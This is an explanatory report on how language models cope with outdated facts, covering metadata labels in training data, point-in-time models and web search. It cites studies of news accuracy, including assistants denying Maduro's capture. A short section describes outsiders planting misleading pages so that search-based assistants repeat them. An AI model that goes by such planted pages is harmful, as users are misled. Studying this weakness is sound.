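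Statutes are harder, because an amendment often changes a few words and leaves the rest in force. Someone has to merge it into the old text to produce the current law. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

Medicine seems to lack a general record of which guideline replaced which. Zeng and colleagues had to reconstruct the links with GPT-5. They began with 3,411 series of related guidelines and identified 1,266 direct revisions, but could get the full text of both versions for only 379. Software maintainers keep this record themselves by putting deprecation warnings in their libraries.

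### When the record has gaps

Outdated citations are easy to detect with a complete record of what has been replaced. Shah and colleagues tested this with internet standards, whose publisher keeps an index of which standard has replaced which. Four models checked answers that cited a replaced standard. They received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. When the prompt also contained the correct entry from the index, the models each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations.

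The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each model caught. In the second column, the incomplete record wrongly listed the old standard as in force. In the third, it showed only that it contained no replacement, which was true.

| Model | No record | Listed as in force | No replacement recorded | In force, with a warning about gaps |
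|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. How much a missing entry should count depends on how complete the record is. If it lists 99% of replacements, a missing entry divides the odds that someone has replaced the standard by 100. If it lists only half, a missing entry halves those odds, and two abstracts with nearly the same wording can easily outweigh that. The models at first had no information about how complete the record was, so it was somewhat reasonable for them to rely on it.

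With the warning about gaps, the models other than Gemma again caught most of the cases they had been missing. The warning also brought back an error that the record had prevented. Some of the older standards in the test were still valid because newer ones had updated them without replacing them. GPT-5.5 wrongly treated 8 of these 48 standards as replaced when it had no record, none with the incomplete record, and 8 again with the warning. After the warning, GPT-5.5 seems to have stopped relying on the record instead of giving it less weight.

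The form that models have to fill in may be part of the problem. In a follow-up test, Shah and colleagues let the models report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 14 of the 24 affected citations, most of which it had previously passed without comment. The other three models rarely or never used the option.

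## Does it help to keep dates and sources in the training data?

In the test with internet standards, models caught nearly every outdated citation when the prompt included the right index entry. Developers can also provide this kind of information during training by keeping dates and sources attached to the documents. Most text loses its dates and sources before training, at several steps.

### From a web page to a training batch

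Suppose Anna Rees published an article, "Council approves new bridge", in a Welsh newspaper on 14 March 2016. In August 2021, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) stores the page's code, its address and the time of the download. The author's name and the publication date are somewhere in the code, in a format that differs from site to site.

Software then extracts the article from the surrounding menus and advertisements, and may also remove the line with the author and date. The web address often remains in a separate field, as it does for each page in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. But Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) observe in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers systematically discard sources, authors and time stamps before training.

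The next step removes duplicates. For *JT-Safe*, Feng and colleagues did this by comparing web addresses, text and meaning. If twelve websites carried the bridge article, only one copy remains. It may come from a site that copied the article in 2018, in which case its address and date are those of the copy. Corrections can also get lost, because if the newspaper changed one wrong figure, the old and new versions are almost identical and the software may keep the old one.

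Filters then select the better pages. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu used a model to score each page's educational value from 0 to 5 and kept only pages that scored at least 3. The score doesn't measure whether a page is current. The filter could keep a clear explanation of a repealed law and would probably drop a two-sentence correction notice.

Finally, software converts the text to tokens and packs documents into sequences of equal length. In the experiments with FineWeb-Edu, a sequence had 4,096 tokens, and the model processed a batch of 504 sequences, or about two million tokens, before each update of its weights. The model receives only these tokens, so it doesn't get the web address or date stored with a document unless someone has written them into the text.

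Packing can add false context. The bridge article may follow an unrelated page about car insurance, and the model may use that page to predict the article's first words. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, prevented the model from using unrelated pages this way, which made training 25% faster and improved the results. Packing may also split a long article across two sequences, leaving the second without the headline. The researchers in both FineWeb-Edu studies therefore repeated the label at the start of every sequence.

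### Download dates and publication dates

The download date is the easiest date to keep, but it shows only that the text was written by then. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every year's crawl also contains older pages. If a crawler downloads a 2012 article about President Obama in 2019 and a developer labels it "2019", the model learns that Obama was president in 2019. A wrong date can be worse than none, because an undated article doesn't link its claims to the wrong year.

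A publication date is better but harder to get, because software has to find it in the page's web address or code. Some recorded dates are also wrong. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) mention errors from digitizing printed pages.

Even a correct publication date doesn't show when each statement in the text is true. A 2016 article about the bridge may describe its predecessor, which opened in 1931, and the traffic the council expects in 2030.

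### A year in front of every text

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2022) is the usual reference for training with a year in front of the text. Dhingra and colleagues noticed that a model trained on both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers", without dates, has low confidence in either team, which is the problem that the averaging formula describes.

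Their remedy was to train a model to predict

P(y | x, t)

where x is a sentence with a gap, y is the missing text and t is the year. For a 2017 news sentence about how "the ___ election could hit euro", y is "French". In practice, the software simply writes "year: 2017" in front of the sentence. The researchers trained models this way on news from 2010 to 2018, with an equal number of articles from each year. A control model received the same articles without the years.

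The test set, TempLAMA, has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries built from Wikidata about facts that change. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", the answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The score, from 0 to 100, measures word overlap with the right answer.

| Model size | Trained without years | Trained with years |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million weights | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| 770 million weights | 26.6 | 28.2 |
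| 11 billion weights | 28.4 | 30.5 |

These gains are small, given that the control model received no year as input and so had to name the same team for Ronaldo in 2012 and 2019. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of training with years from the benefit of including a year in the question.

The medium-sized model with years also scored higher on 2019 and 2020, after its training data ended (22.2 against 19.8). But it was only better at repeating facts that had stayed the same, and neither model predicted any of the changes in those years.

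Including years in the training data meant that the model needed much less training to update. When the researchers added news from 2019, the model with years needed 10,000 further training steps to match one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, and it forgot little about earlier years. The control model forgot old facts as it learned the new ones.

Only 3.9% of the sentences in the news data mention a year between 2010 and 2018. The prefix can help because it gives the others an approximate date. Because the date is approximate, some errors remain. For example, a sentence in a 2017 article about the 1966 World Cup gets the label 2017.

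### Web addresses as labels

Gao and colleagues tried the same idea with sources, in a method they call MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document comes after a line naming its website, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The training loss counts only the document's tokens, so the model can use this line to predict the document but isn't trained to predict the line.

The last 10% of training uses ordinary text without addresses, since users don't type an address before a question. When addresses were instead kept throughout training, the model averaged 50.3 across ten standard tests if it was given no address, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

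With the final stage, a model with 1.6 billion weights scored 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens for the same score, so training with the addresses took a third less data. Models with 600 million to 8 billion weights also improved.

Adding a web address to the prompt changed the model's score on a test of common-sense questions. It scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Addresses that don't exist, such as www.factquizmaster.com, also helped. The model can't have learned how reliable an invented website is, so it must have responded to words like "fact" and "quiz", which anyone can put in an address.

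In another version, the researchers replaced each website's name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average score was again 56.7. So the labels used in training need to show which documents belong together, but they don't need to be meaningful.

This fits the earlier experiment with aliases, in which models learned to rely more on text marked with one meaningless tag than on text marked with another. But short descriptions of the topic, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well (56.6) even though they don't identify a source, so the result isn't evidence that MeCo's models learned which websites to rely on. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to favor useful sources or only to organize its training text better.

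### Which labels speed up training

In May 2025, Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of label, using models with 1.5 billion weights. A model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format didn't speed up training.

In November, a follow-up by Fan and colleagues revised this conclusion. The earlier labels were too coarse, with only three quality levels. Two-digit quality scores worked about as well as addresses, and more specific descriptions of topic and format reduced the tokens needed by about 20%. The table shows average scores on nine tests after 100 billion tokens.

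| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Website only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address, after the website | 46.9 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |

The differences are about one point at most. A model trained with both addresses and two-digit quality scores ended no better than one trained with either alone.

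In the May study, Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the MeCo result. When they used MeCo's schedule of 90% labelled text followed by 10% ordinary text, the average score was 46.7, the same as without labels. Their own method mixed labelled and unlabelled text throughout. They suggest that different data, models or test software may explain the failure. Two groups have found that web addresses speed up training, but the size of the effect depends on details that nobody has identified.

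Some of the apparent progress also comes from copying. The end of a web address often summarizes the page, as in "/council-approves-new-bridge", so the model can copy the headline from it. This lowers the training loss without teaching the model anything about the bridge.

### Labels can hurt on short questions

A model that usually gets a label may not learn to work without one. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They built 32 grammars from five two-way choices. In different versions of the experiment, a label in front of each text revealed none, some or all of these choices. In the versions with labels, half of the training texts still had blanks instead.

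In the test, each model received the first few symbols of an unlabeled text and had to complete it according to one of the grammars. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Symbols given | No labels in training | Three choices revealed | All five revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

With prompts of only five symbols, the model trained on full labels never succeeded, and its activations contained almost no information about which grammar had produced the text. With longer prompts, it could recognize the grammar from the symbols, and the gap mostly disappeared.

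A collapse to zero is unlikely in a chatbot, because a few words of English reveal more than five symbols of an artificial language do. But there are signs of the same weakness in real text. In their May study, Fan and colleagues found a clear benefit from addresses only when the prompt contained five solved examples (47.8 with addresses, 46.7 without). When the prompt contained no examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Feng and colleagues report in *JT-Safe-V2* that when users wrote brief instructions, their model often failed to use the background it had learned. They added a training stage in which the system prompt calls for careful and safe answers.

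This is a serious limitation because people who ask "What is the legal drinking age?" give a model no label and little text that could take its place.

### What JT-Safe's annotations contribute

*JT-Safe* adds more information to training documents than a year or an address. Feng and colleagues annotated documents with their time, place and author, the website or journal they came from, and how popular and authoritative that source is. They also added the subject, the intended audience and possible safety risks. They used these annotations for 1.5 trillion of the model's 6.2 trillion training tokens. The attributes they list don't include whether anyone has retracted or replaced the text.

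The report's headline result is an average improvement of 1.79% on safety and trustworthiness over a Qwen model of similar size. It matches the average of two differences in the published scores:

((97.32 − 95.62) + (69.80 − 67.92)) / 2 = 1.79

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because Alibaba trained the Qwen model on different data, with a different design and different post-training. The first difference comes from four tests of how models handle harmful or sensitive requests, which have little to do with dates and sources. The second comes from a single test, Chinese SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions in Chinese.

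Feng and colleagues also compared their own models with and without annotated data. Before post-training, the scores on Chinese SimpleQA were 29.1 without annotations and 29.7 with them. After post-training, the scores were 59.3 and 69.8. The gap may have grown because post-training taught the model to use what it had learned from the annotations, as the researchers believe. But they describe the two models' post-training in different terms, and it included a reward for answers that reliable training documents support, so the gap may come partly from the post-training itself.

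They also report a lower training loss with annotations. Any informative label should lower the loss, just as knowing the date saved 0.72 bits in the office-holder example. The lower loss doesn't show that the model is more accurate when the label is absent.

The 2026 successor adds annotations about a text's purpose and its reasoning, such as causes and conditions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned four models with and without the annotations and changed nothing else. With the annotations, their own model gained 2.5 points on Chinese SimpleQA and 4.9 on TruthfulQA. Qwen's largest model gained 0.6 points on Chinese SimpleQA but lost 0.3 on TruthfulQA, and 1.5 and 2.2 on two Chinese knowledge exams.

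A model may need annotations in pre-training before it can benefit from them later, which would explain the difference. This result is the best evidence in either report that annotations can make answers more correct. But the researchers added all the annotations together, so the gain could come from the notes on reasoning rather than the dates or sources.

### Faster training or more correct answers?

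Most of the tests used to support the claims of faster training measure common sense, reading and school science, and only a few measure whether a model gets facts right. The table shows the main results from those few. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Study | Label | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhingra and colleagues | Year | TempLAMA | 26.6 | 28.2 |
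| Gao and colleagues | Website | MMLU | 36.1 | 36.3 |
| Gao and colleagues | Website | TruthfulQA | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| Fan and colleagues | Full address | MMLU | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| Feng and colleagues, before post-training | Many | Chinese SimpleQA | 29.1 | 29.7 |
| Feng and colleagues, fine-tuning | Many | Chinese SimpleQA | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Feng and colleagues, fine-tuning | Many | TruthfulQA | 81.5 | 86.5 |

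All the differences are positive, but several are too small to mean much. The gain of 0.2 points on MMLU is two questions in a sample of 1,000, and each model was trained only once. The gain of 3.3 points on TruthfulQA is larger, but an ordinary model with more training data gained 2.6. An address may therefore only help a model learn sooner what it would have learned anyway.

Some developers label training texts to use data more efficiently and train faster. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, gives these reasons for putting labels for content type, language, domain and source in front of each text. It does not list a date among the labels.

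The clearest gains in correctness come from tests that give the date or place in the question as well as in training. TempLAMA questions include the year, and those in the news experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, where labels added 1.7 to 2.8 points, include the country. Labels seem to make a model somewhat better at using a date or place it is given. None of these tests shows that a model trained with dates names the current office-holder when the question has no date, or that a model trained with sources repeats fewer false claims.

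Keeping dates and sources in the training data can help, but doesn't always. In the averaging formula, these labels improve the model's estimate of P(answer | question, c), which links each context c to its answer. If a question has no date, the model still has to infer c.

### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

Developers can also use dates to decide which documents to leave out. A point-in-time model is trained only on text from before a fixed date. Economists want such models for backtesting, since putting an earlier date in the prompt doesn't reliably stop a model from using information from later years.

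ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series built by He and colleagues, has one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. The researchers also had to filter the post-training data, since a sample conversation about TikTok would give the 1999 model information from after its period. They used GPT-4.1 to screen the conversations and kept only those it classified with high confidence as possible before 2000.

To check whether later text had leaked into the training data, the researchers gave each model a list of presidents with the years they took office and had it complete the next name. No model gave the right name for a president elected after its cutoff. Removing later text did not make the models reliable about earlier presidents, though. They got only 67 of 83 right, and all ten models with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush instead of Barack Obama as the president who took office in 2009.

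These models are also weak assistants. An automatic judge preferred their answers to those of a small Qwen model, which had trained on about 31 times as much text, in only 13% to 17% of comparisons. Newer point-in-time models have narrowed this gap. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly (2026) trained yearly models with up to 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text, and they came close to ordinary models of similar size on many tests. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes another model designed to keep out later knowledge.

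The download date is enough to keep later events out of the training data, because a page downloaded in 2015 can't contain news from 2016. But a model trained on pages downloaded in 2015 doesn't necessarily reflect what people wrote that year, since the pages may be much older. A difference between two yearly models is also weak evidence that a fact has changed. Su and colleagues compared Kelly's models for 2017 to 2024 and found that the models' probabilities varied relatively strongly even for some timeless facts, such as that a meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it hits a planet's surface.

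Maintaining a separate model for each year is expensive. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) instead trained several smaller models, called experts, on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions. For a question dated 2018, the system excludes every expert whose slice ends later. This reduced errors caused by later knowledge by up to 15%. For a question about today, the system uses all the experts, so those trained on old text still affect the answer.

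### Teaching a model to name its training document

Putting dates and addresses before a text helps a model predict what follows, but it doesn't teach the model to name the source of an answer. The experiment with aliases suggested that the label should come after the text to teach this.

Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues proposed source-aware training in 2024. Gao and colleagues describe it as putting an identifier at the end of each document, so the model learns to predict the identifier from the text. According to Fan and colleagues, the method aims to teach the model to cite the documents it learned from, and it takes only a light additional stage after pre-training.

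In *Beyond URLs*, a model trained with two-digit quality scores at the end of each document learned to predict the scores very accurately. This didn't improve its other answers, possibly because the training put too much weight on predicting the scores. Identifiers are much harder to learn than quality scores, because there are only a few dozen scores but billions of documents in a web collection.

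A correct identifier would let the user check an answer against the document, but the answer could still be false, since the document may be wrong or out of date. Someone who asks when the Welsh council approved its bridge could open the article and see the date, if duplicate removal had kept the newspaper's own version rather than the 2018 copy.

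## Do web search and a date in the prompt close the gaps?

A model with web search can look up a source for a fact, so it doesn't have to remember where it learned it. When someone asks about the Welsh bridge, it can find the newspaper's article, read the date and give the user a link. Search can supply much of what training text leaves out about time, source and standing, if someone has published it. The software still has to put the current date and the user's country in the prompt, because search can't supply them.

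### From a question to a sourced answer

Suppose a user asks who runs a certain company. A searching assistant has to

- notice that the answer may have changed since its training data ended;
- decide to search;
- pick good sources from the results;
- read their dates and compare them with today's date;
- settle conflicts between the sources, or between a source and what it learned in training;
- tell the user the answer's date and source.

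If an assistant got each of these right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all six right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). In practice, a later step can make up for an earlier error. An assistant that searches before every answer will find the new chief executive even if it had no reason to expect a change. But if it doesn't search, the later steps can't help, because it has only its weights to rely on.

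### The capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why this had happened and reported their replies in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen". Claude first made the same error, stating that nothing of the kind had happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025, but then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Google's chatbot also got the news right, while Perplexity's did not.

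Wired attributed the wrong answers to the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used, and called them "expected behavior". The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). It gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search.

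The cutoff explains why ChatGPT's weights contained nothing about the raid, but not why ChatGPT didn't search. Claude's cutoff was only four months later, and it recovered by searching. It found ten sources that morning, so the news was available to any system that searched. However, one answer on each of two days doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails to search, and OpenAI may have adjusted the system after Wired's article appeared.

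Perplexity's failure is more surprising, because the company sells its product as a search tool. It answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation on it. If the unusual content of the question triggered the flag, the system reduced computation for the kind of news that people most need to search for.

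### When a search is worth the time

Search uses computing power and makes the user wait. According to the Tow Center's article in CJR, companies therefore use automated routing systems, which determine from the prompt and its context whether to search. The companies don't disclose how these systems work.

A sensible rule resembles the one for clarifying questions. A search is worthwhile if

P(answer has changed) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of searching

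Suppose each holder of an office serves exactly five years. If the average question arrives 15 months after the model's cutoff, as in the earlier example, the office will have changed hands in 15/60, or a quarter, of cases. It is worth waiting a few seconds for a search to avoid the risk of an outdated answer, but a question about the capital of France doesn't need one.

This estimate requires today's date. A model that treats its training cutoff as today's date would calculate that zero months have passed and that the chance of a change is therefore zero. A date in the prompt corrects this only if the model uses it, and the experiments with stated years showed that a model can repeat the right year without adjusting its verb tenses.

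Even a model that uses the date perfectly can't predict a military raid. In Maduro's case, though, the question contained the news. If a user refers to an event that a model has no record of, the model should search, because either it is out of date or the user is mistaken.

### Pages that never reached the training data

In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian technology company Yandex, a small model that could search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger model that could not. Yandex's factual tests avoid facts that change over time. One question, for instance, is which city gave the jalapeño pepper its name. Outdated knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the larger model did worse.

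To find the reason, the researchers collected web pages that helped to answer the test questions, confirmed that training on these pages raised the scores, and checked whether the pages were in their training data. Only 35% were in the final collection. Filters had removed another 24%, and Yandex had never collected the remaining 41%. Adding dates and sources to training documents can't help with pages missing from the data, but a web search can still find them. These percentages apply to one company's data and may differ elsewhere.

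Search results can also make answers worse. When the Yandex team added related documents that didn't contain the answer, scores fell by 30% to 40%. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory would then answer only 36 to 42. The team traced this to training examples whose documents always contained the answer, which taught the model to rely on them too much. Training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%, which would leave 54 correct answers. An assistant that searches before every answer therefore needs to be good at ignoring irrelevant results.

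Developers also reuse answers from search systems as training text, which can put outdated facts back into a model. One of Yandex's examples gives the hockey player Alexander Ovechkin's age as 40 and adds his birth date, 17 September 1985. The birth date stays correct, but the age was correct for only one year and was already wrong when Yandex's report came out in November 2026. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* criticizes the example for a different reason, that the model may learn to add birth dates nobody asked for.

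### What broadcasters found in 3,000 answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how assistants answer questions about the news (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 shared questions, and some of their own, in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated more than 3,000 answers.

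Of 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems, including outdated facts, affected 20%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
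| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the 45% would fall to about 34%, the average for the other three assistants. Asking the assistants to use one broadcaster's reports probably made sourcing harder than in ordinary use. The journalists were also judging how rival products treated their own employers' work. Accuracy is easier to judge impartially, and the four assistants were almost equal on it, at 18% to 22%.

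The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems, and its examples show that assistants often gave outdated answers even after searching. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died, and ChatGPT cited a source that named his successor, Leo XIV. Both systems had the information they needed and still gave the old answer, like the models that named a footballer's old club even though his current Wikipedia page was in the prompt.

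In other cases, the assistant repeated an old source correctly but ignored its date. Relying on a 2023 article, Copilot said NATO had 30 members, although it had 32 by the time of the answer. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was "underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. The question of how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake was among the hardest. Death tolls rise for weeks after a disaster, so articles can give different figures that were all correct when published.

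Some errors came from misjudging what a source was or what missing information meant. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France program as evidence. Perplexity found nothing about a salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not given one. Models had made a similar mistake with missing entries in the index of internet standards.

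Among the assistants' answers that the BBC rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% about six months later, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The improvement may be larger, because the earlier study used paid versions of three of the four assistants.

The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that the organizers were interested in repeating the research regularly. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures describe models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have long since replaced.

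### News questions in 2026

Newer models did well on a stricter but narrower test. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February. The questions came from same-day BBC reports in six languages, and each began with the date. With search on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%.

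The researchers also switched search off for the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, even though the questions still stated the date. The date gives a model no information about what has happened since its cutoff. Scores without search were this high partly because each question had five options. A model that could answer 46% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score about 57%.

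Every question stated the date and was about a recent event, so the test doesn't show how well the models decide to search when a user gives no such hint. The answer options also raised accuracy, which fell from 87% to about 70% when the researchers asked the questions without them on one day in April.

The model had failed to find relevant material in 39% of the errors, and had misread the right source in only 3%. In another 33%, it had found a source on the same topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC report in Hindi gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%. When asked about this in Hindi, a model with search found an English industry website that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

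Suzgun and colleagues count this as an error because the BBC article was the answer key. But two sources disagreed, and a good answer would have given both figures with their sources. Another article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. Models that answered 4,096 kilometers, the standard and more exact figure, were marked wrong. Some of the 33% are therefore unresolved conflicts between sources, which the models could not report in a multiple-choice format.

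All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap comes from the topics, since BBC Hindi publishes more local news. Location may also contribute, because all the questions came from servers in the United States, where search engines may favor pages in English. A user in India might get better results.

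Models also sometimes replaced the retrieved evidence with their own reasoning or prior beliefs, which accounted for 8% of all errors and 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro is also the model that described search results from 2026 as possible satire in its reasoning.

Other tests from 2026 had less favorable results. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This may be consistent with the high scores on BBC questions, because a written answer makes many claims. If an answer makes ten claims and each has a 95.6% chance of being right, at least one will be wrong 36% of the time. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026.

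### True news and false premises

ChatGPT rejected a true premise when it denied that Maduro had been captured. Suzgun and colleagues tested for the opposite error by changing one detail in questions about real events. For example, a BBC article described the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked for the makeup of the group of six survivors. One option, six friends and three mountain guides, described the nine victims, so it could not be right for a group of six. The expected answer was that there was not enough information.

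| Model | Noticed the false detail | Gave the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four models answered 88% to 96% of the unaltered questions correctly. With only 100 altered questions per model, small differences mean little, but GPT-5's score on them is close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options.

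The right-hand column probably underrates models that noticed the problem. Another question attributed a 53% figure to the Heritage Foundation, when it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that replied "53%, but the figure comes from a different organization" would help the user, but on this test it would have to choose between "53%" and "insufficient information".

Telling a model to trust users more, or to trust them less, can't solve both problems. If it accepts whatever a question assumes, it will describe survivors it knows nothing about, and if it rejects every unfamiliar claim, it will deny real news. In both cases it needs to check the premise itself. A search for "avalanche survivors" may return articles about the avalanche without revealing that the description in the question is of the victims.

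### Pages written to mislead

With search, an outsider can influence a model's answers without access to its training, perhaps just by publishing a page that the search system finds. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported on one such source in July. In September, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported findings by the press freedom organization Reporters Without Borders (RSF). In the February news test, the Arabic site of the state broadcaster RT was among the sources GPT-4o-mini cited most for questions in Arabic.

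These outlets publish under their own names, so a developer who wants to exclude them can block their addresses. A new website with an innocent-sounding name would be harder to block. A citation alone doesn't prove that a page changed an answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Testing this requires asking the model the same question before and after the page appears.

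The British fact-checking organization Full Fact has done something close to this with accurate pages. Since February 2026, it has asked major models about claims just before publishing articles on those claims. In the first five months it identified 39 major errors, such as treating an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. Some models gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's new articles, while others kept repeating the error.

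A newly published page can therefore change an assistant's answer within days. A stranger's website might not rank as high in search results as the site of a well-known organization like Full Fact. But a stranger can publish the same false claim on many sites, and repetition made models favor even weak sources over a government agency. Publishing false claims is most likely to work on subjects that hardly anyone else has written about, as with the advice to eat rocks.

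Full Fact's results also show a limit that better search can't remove. For the first hours or days after a false picture appears, there may be no reliable page about it. Until there is one, the best answer is that nobody has confirmed the picture yet. Assistants rarely give such answers. In the EBU study, they declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

### What developers tell models and users

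Developers describe search to users as a solution to the knowledge cutoff. In marketing quoted by CJR, OpenAI promises that "ChatGPT will choose to search the Web based on what you ask." Anthropic's documentation describes access to web content "beyond its knowledge cutoff". Neither description explains how users can recognize an answer given without a search. The Tow Center therefore calls the Maduro answers a product defect and rejects the idea that users should expect them.

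Developers' public instructions to models are more careful. Anthropic, for example, advises Claude to answer like a well-informed person from its cutoff month. Someone who has been out of touch for a year and hears that a president has been captured would say "I hadn't heard" and look it up. By that standard, Claude's answer about Maduro was reasonable except for its poor first sentence, while ChatGPT's was wrong in both tone and fact.

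It is hard to tell how much such instructions help. Suzgun and colleagues could quote default system prompts for only two of the five leading systems in the February news test, Grok and Claude. The systems also differ in their models and search engines, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the prompt. A fair test would give one model the same questions with and without the date, the cutoff and the advice to search.

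### An answer with its date, assumption and source

The EBU toolkit lists what a good answer to a news question needs, including up-to-date facts, the right degree of certainty and sources that users can check. In one example from the BBC's part of the study, the UK was about to ban the sale and supply of disposable vapes, but Gemini's answer was that buying them would become illegal.

Suppose someone asks in December 2026, "Can I still get disposable vapes?" An assistant could answer, "If you are in the UK, no shop may sell them. The ban on sale and supply began on 1 June 2025, but it does not make buying one an offense. This comes from government guidance, which I checked on 5 December 2026."

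This takes only a few more words than a plain "no". A reader in Canada can see that the answer doesn't apply there, and someone who finds a copy in 2029 can see that it needs checking. A reader who doubts the point about buying can open the guidance.

The date in the answer can still mislead, because it shows when the assistant read the page, not when someone wrote it. "Checked on 30 May 2025" would have made the vaccine trial in Oxford look current, although the article was from 2006. The assistant should therefore also give the page's own date, or say that it has none.

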